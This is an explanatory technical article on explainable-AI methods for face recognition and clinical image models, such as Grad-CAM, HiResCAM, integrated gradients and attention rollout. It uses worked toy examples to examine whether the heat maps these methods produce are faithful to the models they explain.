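# Explainable AI for face recognition and clinical models: the methods in use and whether they are faithful

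## What is being explained, and what makes an explanation faithful

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning concerned with showing people why a model produced a given output. This matters in face recognition, where an examiner has to decide whether a computer match justifies treating someone as a suspect, and in medicine, where a clinician has to decide whether a software warning should change a patient's treatment. In both fields, the software typically gives a number without a reason. The number comes from a neural network with millions of parameters or a statistical model that combines many variables, and nobody can read the reason directly from the parameters. Researchers have therefore built software that produces explanations, such as a heat map laid over the image, a score for each variable, or a paragraph of written reasons. These explanations can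 convince a reader even when they are wrong about the model.

### Three kinds of model

A face matcher compares two images. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face; Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, give 512 numbers as a common length. The matcher then computes a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings a and b:

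s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) each have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so their score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Identical embeddings would score 1. The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold accepts fewer impostor pairs (images of two different people) but also rejects more genuine pairs (two images of the same person). Operators set it very strictly. The US standards institute NIST runs a continuing test of matchers, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives the test's default false match rate as 0.000001, or one impostor pair in a million. At that setting, an entry from the company Iris ID that ranked slightly above the middle of a field of more than 350 rejected about 1% of genuine pairs in its best category.

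Verification compares one new image, the probe, with one stored image. Identification searches for the probe in a gallery of many stored images. Some searches only rank the gallery, while others must also return no match when the person is not in it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) calls a search with the threshold at zero "investigation" and one with a threshold above zero "identification".

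Verification and identification need different explanations. Suppose, as a toy example, that the gallery holds person A with embedding (0.8, 0.6) and person B with (0, 1), and the probe is (0.6, 0.8). A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.80. Each coordinate contributes 0.48 to A's score, but A's lead over B comes entirely from the first coordinate, which favours A by 0.48, while the second favours B by 0.32. The questions "Why does this probe match A?" and "Why A rather than B?" therefore have different answers, even for the same probe and network. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) defines an explanation for verification as a heat map on each of the two images, and for identification as maps on the top few gallery images, marking the pixels that resemble the probe.

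A search result also depends on who else is in the gallery. When Kim and colleagues added 10,000 other people to a gallery of 202 people from a surveillance benchmark, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 62.0% to 48.4%.

A medical image classifier takes an X-ray or a scan and outputs a probability for each finding on its list, such as 0.82 for pneumonia and 0.10 for a collapsed lung. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) studies a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Each output needs its own explanation, because a region that raises the probability of "malignant" may lower the probability of "benign".

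A risk model uses data from a patient's record, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values and earlier diagnoses, to estimate the probability of an event such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. The inputs have names that clinicians understand, so an explanation can be a list of variables with a score for each.

### Explanations made after training

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. The alternative is to build a model whose own calculation is readable. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) does this for faces with a network that compares small patches of the two images and adds up the results, so each patch's contribution is already part of the score. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) nonetheless describes post-hoc methods as the dominant choice for deep networks,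 because they are flexible and leave the trained network unchanged.

A post-hoc explanation adds a second layer of approximation. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain in which the model approximates the world and the explanation approximates the model. Accuracy tests compare the model's outputs with patients' actual conditions. They do not measure faithfulness, which is whether the explanation matches the model.

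The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from research on natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Poolpol and colleagues give a definition of faithfulness that suits heat maps, in which an explanation should pick out all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

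### A worked example: the hospital marker

Imagine a chest X-ray model simple enough to write on one line. Hospitals often put a small marker in the corner of an X-ray, and an opacity is a pale area in the lung that may be pneumonia. The model is:

score = 0.9 × (hospital marker present) + 0.1 × (opacity present)

Each bracket is 1 if the thing is in the image and 0 if it is not.

| Marker | Opacity | Score |
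|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 |
| No | No | 0.0 |

A clinician sees an X-ray with both an opacity and a corner marker, and wants to know why the model gave it a score of 1.0. One procedure returns a heat map that highlights the opacity. A radiologist would point to the same spot, but the map is wrong about the model, because erasing the opacity only lowers the score to 0.9. Another procedure returns a map that highlights the corner marker. This map looks like a malfunction but is correct, since covering the marker lowers the score to 0.1. The example is only slightly exaggerated, as researchers have found real X-ray networks that rely on markers.

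Accuracy may not reveal that a model relies on the marker. If the marker appears on every available X-ray with an opacity and on no others, only the top and bottom rows of the table occur, and the model makes no mistakes. A second model with the weights swapped, 0.1 for the marker and 0.9 for the opacity, would produce identical scores on all these images. Oh and Jin make the general point that two models that predict alike on all the available data have identical validation records, so no check that uses only those records can tell them apart.

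The same heat map on the opacity is faithful to the swapped model and unfaithful to the original, so a good-looking map proves nothing about the model. It would be evidence only if the procedure would have produced a different map for a model that relies on the marker, and inspecting the map cannot establish that. Poolpol and colleagues mention that the structure of the image, the preprocessing, and built-in tendencies of the network can each make a map highlight the lesion, whether or not the model used it.

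### Faithfulness and the properties that people mistake for it

Researchers judge explanations on at least four properties besides faithfulness, and the two maps from the example come out differently on most of them.

| Property | Compared with | Map on the opacity | Map on the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | What the output depended on | Low | High |
| Plausibility | What an expert expects to see | High | Low |
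| Localisation | The region that experts outlined | High | None |
| Stability | The explanation after a rerun, retraining or small change to the image | Could be either | Could be either |
| Usefulness | What the reader needs to decide | Misleading | A reason to discount the score |

According to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), an explanation's plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases. Researchers can therefore measure it by asking people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the correct answer. An explanation that cites an opacity as a sign of pneumonia is medically correct, but it is unfaithful if the model barely used the opacity.

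Localisation measures the overlap between the heat map and a region that experts have marked. The score reflects agreement with the experts, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, even though having a number makes it look more objective. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the same practice for text, where researchers often score plausibility by how closely the highlighted words resemble the words that people marked. Overlap supports a claim of faithfulness only if we assume that the model already uses the lesion, which is what the explanation was meant to establish.

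The two measures can give different results in practice. Zhang and Günther compared their FAME method with an older one, FullGradCAM, on photographs of everyday objects with boxes drawn around them. FullGradCAM overlapped better with the boxes, at 33.1% against 29.1% on the middle of three settings. But removing the 10% of pixels that FAME ranked highest lowered the network's performance more than removing FullGradCAM's top 10%, although FullGradCAM was slightly ahead once half the pixels were removed. Zhang and Günther point out that a network may not need every part of an object to classify it, so a map that fills the box is not necessarily better. Poolpol and colleagues saw something similar in breast MRI. In the malignant scan they show, every method that explains a specific output highlighted the lesion, but across the test set the methods differed substantially in how well they found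 the regions that affected the output. Their network was right only 57% of the time, so the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

An explanation procedure can be stable without being faithful. One that always highlights the opacity is perfectly stable but worthless as a guide to the marker model. If a procedure gives two conflicting maps for the same model and image, however, they cannot both be faithful. After retraining, maps may differ because the model itself has changed. If retraining moved the weights to 0.2 for the marker and 0.8 for the opacity, a faithful map would have to change too, so an unchanged map would be suspect.

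How useful an explanation is depends on what the reader needs. Poolpol and colleagues describe a faithful map as clinically uninformative when the model relies on a confounder, a feature that accompanies the disease in the data without being part of it. This slightly understates the map's value. A map that highlights a marker in the image gives the clinician no information about the patient's lungs, but it is a good reason to ignore the model's score, provided the clinician recognises the marker and believes the map.

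The opacity map is the more dangerous of the two. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. A clinician using the opacity map is in much the same position.

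Anyone can check the example by reading its formula, but real models can't be checked this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process, so researchers assess faithfulness through indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The same is true of image networks and complicated risk models.

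### Why faces are the harder case

A radiologist can outline a lesion, which gives testers a fixed reference for checking an explanation. The outline does not show what the model used, but a map that misses the lesion entirely is at least a reason to investigate. Face recognition has no comparable reference, because nobody can outline the pixels that make a face belong to a particular person. *Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020), an early benchmark for face explanations, notes that XAI in general lacks a ground truth to compare explanations with. It describes faces as especially challenging because the differences between look-alikes are subtle and rarely confined to one compact feature.

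Experiments with small patches suggest that identity information is spread widely across the face. Ozturk and colleagues trained separate networks on 28×28-pixel patches cut from 112×112 face images, each patch covering a sixteenth of the image. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard and by now easy benchmark, the best of these networks classified 98.8% of pairs correctly, against 99.82% for a network given the whole face. Eight of the 28 patch positions gave more than 98%. If any one of eight patches is nearly enough, no single set of pixels carries the identity. This redundancy has limits. On a benchmark where beards and moustaches vary, the patch that did best on LFW scored only 79.3%, against 93.7% for the whole face.

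Under the standards of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), face examiners compare the shapes of facial features, measure landmarks, and match scars and blemishes. There is no reason to expect an embedding to reflect this method. Kim and colleagues explain that the network blends all the visible cues, from scars to expression and age, into one list of numbers, and that it is difficult to tell which of them contributed to a match.

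A plausible map is also easier to produce for faces. Williford and colleagues report that the area around the eyes and nose dominates the similarity between almost any two faces. A map centred there will look right for nearly every pair, so an examiner learns little from it about the particular pair being compared. They therefore sought only the regions of the probe that resemble the matching person but not a particular other person. This is the "why A rather than B?" question from the toy gallery.

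Impostor pairs, which show two different people, are harder still to explain because the faces differ all over. Zhang and Günther doubt that marking "dissimilar regions" makes sense in every such case, so they show dissimilarity maps for reference but analyze only the regions that make two faces similar. They could not score the face maps by overlap, as they had with the object photographs, so they removed and restored pixels and tracked how verification accuracy changed. Williford and colleagues dealt with the lack of a reference outline differently. They altered one feature of a face by computer, such as the nose or the eyebrows, so that they knew in advance where the difference lay.

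## How heat maps are made for medical image classifiers

A medical image classifier is simpler to explain than a face matcher because its scores depend on one image instead of two. Computer scientists developed most heat-map methods for everyday photographs or text, and medical researchers adopted them with few changes. Nearly all the methods rely on gradients. A gradient is how much the model's score changes per small change in one number in the calculation, such as a pixel's brightness.

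### Which methods medical papers use

Recent reviews agree that Grad-CAM, which marks important regions on a coarse grid, is the most popular method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* covers 32 studies of volumetric scans, of which 21 (65.6%) used Grad-CAM or a close relative, five used layer-wise relevance propagation, four used integrated gradients or simpler gradient maps, and two used methods based on Shapley values. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counts 76 uses of an explanation method, including 36 of Grad-CAM, nine of attention maps and six of SHAP, a Shapley-value method. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* groups 305 studies with post-hoc explanations into broader categories; 163 used visual maps, and 111 scored the importance of input features.

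Many studies use no explanation method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that only 47 of 127 studies used one, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanations in only 40 of 213 studies.

These counts describe research papers, and hospital software may differ. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, name Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen as tools with regulatory approval for detecting cancer in tissue samples. Approval doesn't imply that a tool displays heat maps. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classed explainability as recommended but not essential for AI-based biomarkers. A hospital usually can't add Grad-CAM to a closed product, because the method needs values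 from inside the network. Methods that cover parts of the image and rerun the model don't need those values, but Innani and colleagues note that some need thousands of runs for a single tissue slide.

### Input gradients

The simplest heat map shows how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model:

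S(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the list of pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. The size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image I₀ the same formula approximates it, with the gradient in place of the weights:

w = ∂S/∂I, computed at I₀

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. The heat map shows the absolute value of each pixel's gradient. In a colour image, each pixel has three gradients, and Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value.

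In the hospital-marker model from earlier, the gradients are the weights, 0.9 for the marker and 0.1 for the opacity, so the map correctly ranks the marker first. But the gradients are the same on every X-ray, including one with no marker. A gradient measures how much the score would change if a feature changed, rather than how much the feature contributed to the score. A variant called Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the input's value, so an absent marker gets 0.9 × 0 = 0.

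In deep networks, gradient maps tend to look like noise. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) adds that this noise prevents the maps from being specific to a class in practice. So a map for "malignant" may look much like the map for "benign". Taking absolute values also hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

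A more basic failure occurs when the score saturates, meaning that it has stopped responding to a feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose that a classifier's score depends only on x, the amount of opacity in a lung. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For a faint opacity, at x = 0.5, the gradient of the score is 1, so a gradient-based heat map marks the opacity. For a dense opacity, at x = 2, the gradient is 0, so the map is blank even though the opacity accounts for the whole score.

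### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. They choose a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, and change it gradually into the real image x. The score for pixel i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along this path, and the first factor is the change in the pixel's value. In the opacity example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the method attributes the whole score to the opacity.

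The pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a series of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), and they recommend checking the total each time.

The heat map depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gets a near-zero score from the model, such as a black image for object recognition. With a black baseline, a black pixel in an X-ray has the same value in both images, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero and the pixel's score is zero, however the model uses it. Dark pixels are also affected. If black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel of brightness 0.05 needs an average gradient 16 times as large as a pixel of brightness 0.8 to get the same score. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and one sign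 of a collapsed lung is a dark area without the usual lung texture. A model could rely on that darkness while the map shows almost nothing there.

Checking the total would not reveal this problem, because the other pixels' scores still add up correctly. In a sense the map is correct, because it explains why the X-ray scores higher than a black image, and the two do not differ where the X-ray is black. But a radiologist would rather know why it scores higher than an X-ray of a healthy chest. With a white baseline, the map would instead miss the palest areas, such as bone.

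Preprocessing can also change what a baseline represents. Poolpol and colleagues rescaled their breast MRI scans so that zero stood for average brightness. A baseline of all zeros would then be a uniform grey image, and pixels of average brightness would get no credit.

The path from a black baseline to an X-ray passes through dimmed copies of the X-ray. Some may be darker than anything in the training data, so there is little reason to trust the network's gradients on them.

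Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In their example, the scores were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. They concluded that the network focuses on lesion boundaries. This is a reasonable reading, but the match with visible lesions is better evidence that the heat map is plausible than that it is faithful.

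"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for integrated gradients mainly on mathematical grounds, because the researchers could not think of an experiment that reliably distinguished a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. The paper lists properties that any explanation should have, one of which is that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical explanations. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time, does not always meet this condition.

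They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable variables equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new versions, each requiring a different set of properties.

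People can disagree about the properties even when the proof is valid. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and a patient's values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. The Shapley value assigns half to each, because whichever input is revealed second raises the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

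### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network instead of on the pixels. A convolutional network, the older of the two main types of image network, slides small filters across the image in successive layers. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers called activations. An activation is high where the filter's pattern is present. The grids become coarser in deeper layers, but the patterns become more meaningful. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore use the last convolutional layer, as the best compromise between meaning and position. Their method has four steps:

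1. Compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every activation. For the cell in row i and column j of channel k, this is ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ. The class score is the raw number before the network converts it into a probability.
2. Average the gradients in each channel to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together and keep only positive values: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
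4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, and lay it over the image in colour.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because regions with those values probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the target object. Discarding the negative values also means that a clinician cannot see which regions counted against the diagnosis.

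Software usually rescales the finished heat map so that its highest value is 1. A map whose strongest region contributed 0.02 to the classifier's score then looks as red as one whose strongest region contributed 2. The colours show how regions rank within one image, so comparing them between patients is misleading.

### HiResCAM and the averaging problem

The averaging in the second step can remove information about position. For example, a single channel on a 2×2 grid might have activations [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and gradients [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. The filter's pattern appears in the top-left cell, where it raises the class score, and in the bottom-right cell, where it lowers the score.

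The average gradient is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by this average and produces a blank map. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

L = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | HiResCAM, positive values only |
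|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

HiResCAM keeps the top-left cell, the one that supports the class. Averaging can also make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place. If the top-left gradient were 3 instead of 1, the average would be 0.5, and Grad-CAM would mark both active cells equally, so the bottom-right cell would look like evidence for the diagnosis even though it lowers the score.

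Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. A fully connected layer multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, so the gradients are the weights. The HiResCAM values, before the negative ones are dropped, are therefore the terms that the network adds to a constant to get the score. The proof does not cover earlier layers or networks that end in several fully connected layers.

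Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heat map at the last convolutional layer of many common networks, including the standard ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. These networks average each channel over the whole grid before their single fully connected layer. Every cell in a channel then has the same effect on the score and the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients changes nothing. The gradients in the worked example could not occur in the last convolutional layer of such a network. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to remove the channel averaging from a ResNet and a DenseNet.

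The HiResCAM paper measured each method's error on photographs of everyday objects as its distance from "the locations the model used". The paper's theorem equates those locations with the HiResCAM map, so HiResCAM's error was zero by definition. The measurement therefore shows how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM, but it is the proof that establishes that HiResCAM shows the locations the model used.

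Online workers also compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the modified ResNet. For most types of object, they judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object, even though it was the less faithful of the two. For sofas, 80% of judgements favoured Grad-CAM for focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

In medicine, a Grad-CAM map could mislead a reader about which organ the model used. Draelos and Carin show two examples of lung findings from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had relied on the heart and the body wall. A clinician might have rejected a sound prediction because of the faulty map. Draelos and Carin chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often Grad-CAM makes this error.

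### From grid cells to pixels

Both methods produce a grid much coarser than the image, and the smooth outline that a reader sees comes from interpolating it. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14×14 cells. If a chest X-ray is 40 cm wide, each cell covers almost 3 cm. A standard ResNet or DenseNet usually ends in a 7×7 grid for an image of the same size, with cells almost 6 cm wide. A nodule 1 cm across can fit inside one cell, and the map cannot show where in the cell it lies.

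*Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* notes that Grad-CAM can struggle with small features and describes two later variants meant to give sharper maps. Grad-CAM++ refines the weights, and Layer-CAM combines several layers. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at telling classes apart as they applied it to earlier layers of a ResNet.

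Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels directly beneath it, when it depends on many more. Every 3×3 filter combines neighbouring cells, and each time the network halves the grid, later filters reach twice as far. In the 16-layer version of VGG, a cell in the last convolutional layer lies above a patch of 16×16 pixels, but its value can depend on a window of 196×196 pixels in a 224×224 image. The corner marker on an X-ray could therefore affect a cell above the lung, and the map would then highlight the lung. Pixels near the centre of the window usually matter most, so the assumption is often roughly right, but researchers have had to measure how far it holds in face networks.

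HiResCAM is guaranteed to identify the cells that raised the score, but it does not show which pixels gave those cells their values.

### Attention maps for vision transformers

Many newer medical classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. They usually add a class token, which gathers information from the patches and is used for the final classification. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others in proportion to attention weights, which add up to 1. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights.

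The attention weights look like a ready-made heat map, since they record how much the class token drew from each patch. But by the last layer, each patch's token already contains information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the information back to the input. In each layer they average the weights over the heads to get a matrix W, and then combine it with the identity matrix I:

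A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The identity matrix accounts for the residual connection, which adds each token's old value to the new information. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives an estimate of how much information from each patch reached the class token.

In an example transformer with two layers and two patches, the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2 in both layers, and each patch attends only to itself. After the first layer, the class token is a mixture of 0.5 itself, 0.4 patch 1 and 0.1 patch 2. The second layer keeps half of that mixture and adds another 0.4 of patch 1 and 0.1 of patch 2. The rollout scores are 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for patch 1 and 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 for patch 2.

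Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on language models. In one test, a small transformer predicted whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. They measured how much blanking out each word changed the prediction. These changes had a correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, the two methods' scores had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.13 with input gradients. They warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

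Rollout doesn't use the class score. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, point out that it gives the same map whatever class the model predicts. For the breast MRI network described earlier, one map would have to explain all three classes.

Rollout also leaves out much of what a transformer does. Attention weights determine how much information moves between tokens, but not what the information is or how later layers use it. As *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) explains, a token can receive high attention without mattering to the final class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as an approximation, not a record of how the tokens' values change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) is more favourable, arguing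 that the attention matrices are part of the network's own calculation and so closer to it than gradient-based substitutes. This is a good argument for using rollout to describe how information moves, but that description isn't enough to tell a clinician why the score for "malignant" is high.

Gradient-weighted versions bring the class back in. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

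Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The method starts with the identity matrix as the relevance matrix R and updates it at each layer by the rule R ← R + Ā · R. The row for the class token then gives the heat map. Suppose that in one layer of the toy transformer, the gradient of the "malignant" score is −1 for the attention to patch 1 and 2 for the attention to patch 2. Multiplying these gradients by the attention weights, 0.8 and 0.2, gives −0.8 and 0.4. Negative products are set to zero, so patch 1 gets 0 and patch 2 gets 0.4, whereas rollout ranked patch 1 higher. The method that Barekatain and Glocker call Gradient Attention Rollout also multiplies attention by gradients and keeps the positive part.

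Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to transformers by arranging the patch tokens in a grid and treating them like the cells of a convolutional layer. They have to choose the layer carefully because, if the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens' final values don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Each cell also corresponds less closely to a specific part of the image than in a convolutional network, because every token in a standard vision transformer can use information from the whole image from the first layer onwards. Draelos and Carin's proof covers only convolutional networks, so HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't apply to transformers either.

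Poolpol and colleagues studied a network that processes an MRI scan as a series of slices, then combines the slices with a second transformer. Rollout produces a separate map for each slice, so they multiplied each map by the attention the second transformer gave to that slice. The gradient-based methods did not need this step because they start from the final prediction for the whole scan.

Adding gradients to attention also brings back the saturation problem. If the score has levelled off, a small change in attention to a lesion will not change the score, and the lesion can be missing from the map, just as the dense opacity was.

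## How heat maps are made for face comparison

A face matcher produces a similarity score for two images rather than a class score. A heat map therefore has to show which parts of one image raised or lowered its similarity to the other. If the second image changes, a faithful map of the first may have to change too.

### What the map should show

Researchers have disagreed about how many images an explanation should involve. In 2018, Castanon and Byrne proposed marking the distinctive parts of each face separately. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* argues that the distinctive parts of one face may not be the parts where it resembles or differs from another. For example, a scar may be the most distinctive part of a man's face, but it can't raise his similarity score against a photograph in which a scarf covers it.

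The "why A rather than B?" maps of Williford and colleagues need a triplet of images: the probe, a mate (another image of the same person) and a non-mate (an image of someone else). Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) argue in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* that the triplet does not match how a verification system decides, because the non-mate plays no part in the decision. They split the triplet into two pairs and explain each separately.

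Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi dropped the non-mate in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*. Their maps should show the regions that the model treats as similar if the system declares a match, and the dissimilar regions if it rejects the pair. An earlier definition based on pairs covered only matches, so it would not explain why a passport gate rejected a traveller.

For identification, the same researchers explain the top gallery images one at a time, using the top five in their demonstrations. This treats a search as a series of separate verifications. The case against the triplet definition is weaker here, because a search ranks people against each other. In the earlier toy gallery, separate maps for A and B would not show what produced A's lead of 0.16, which the triplet definition covers.

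### Splitting the similarity score

The simplest gradient method holds the gallery embedding fixed and computes how fast the similarity score changes with each pixel of the probe. A second run with the roles reversed gives the map for the gallery image.

This method fails when the two images are copies of the same photograph. Their score is already at its maximum of 1, so no small change to a pixel can raise it, and the gradient is zero everywhere. The map is blank for much the same reason as the saturated classifier's map for a dense opacity. On ordinary pairs, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, warn that the score's gradient can fluctuate sharply from pixel to pixel, which makes the maps noisy.

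Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*, split the score into parts first. If both embeddings have length 1, the cosine is a sum of products, one for each of the N dimensions:

s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N

xSSAB divides the decision threshold t equally among the N dimensions and compares each dimension's product with its share, t/N. A product that reaches this share supports a match, and a lower one opposes it.

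In the toy gallery, the probe was (0.6, 0.8), A was (0.8, 0.6) and B was (0, 1). If the threshold is 0.90, each dimension's share is 0.45. The products for A are 0.48 and 0.48, so both dimensions count toward a match. The products for B are 0 and 0.80, so the first dimension counts against a match and the second counts toward it.

To make the similarity map, xSSAB sets the weights of the opposing dimensions to zero and computes the gradient of the remaining sum with respect to each pixel. The dissimilarity map uses only the opposing dimensions. It then takes the absolute values of the gradients, averages them over the three colour channels, subtracts the dissimilarity map from the similarity map and blurs the result. As with plain gradient maps, taking absolute values removes the direction of each pixel's effect.

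FGGB, the method that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, computes a separate gradient map for each dimension of the embedding. It takes absolute values and rescales each map to the same overall size, so that a dimension with a faint gradient still counts. It then adds the maps together:

S = Σₖ Gₖ × (aₖbₖ − t/N)

Gₖ is the rescaled gradient map for dimension k, and the term in brackets is its weight. Positive values of S form the similarity map, and negative values form the dissimilarity map. The weights are 0.03 and 0.03 for person A, and −0.45 and 0.35 for person B.

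### What the threshold does to the map

Both methods produce a different map if the operator changes the threshold. If the threshold in the toy example rises from 0.90 to 0.97, each dimension's share of it becomes 0.485, and both of A's products fall below that share. xSSAB would then treat all the evidence for A as opposing a match, although the images, the network and the score of 0.96 have not changed.

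This is partly reasonable, because A has gone from a match to a non-match. The answer to "Why is this a match?" depends on the threshold, unlike the answer to "Why is the score 0.96?" Dividing the threshold equally among the dimensions is harder to defend. Huber and colleagues assume that each dimension should ideally contribute equally to a match, but there is no obvious reason for the evidence in a trained network to be spread so evenly. With a threshold of 0.3 and 512 dimensions, each dimension's share is about 0.0006, so xSSAB counts a product of 0.0005 as evidence against a match even though it raises the score.

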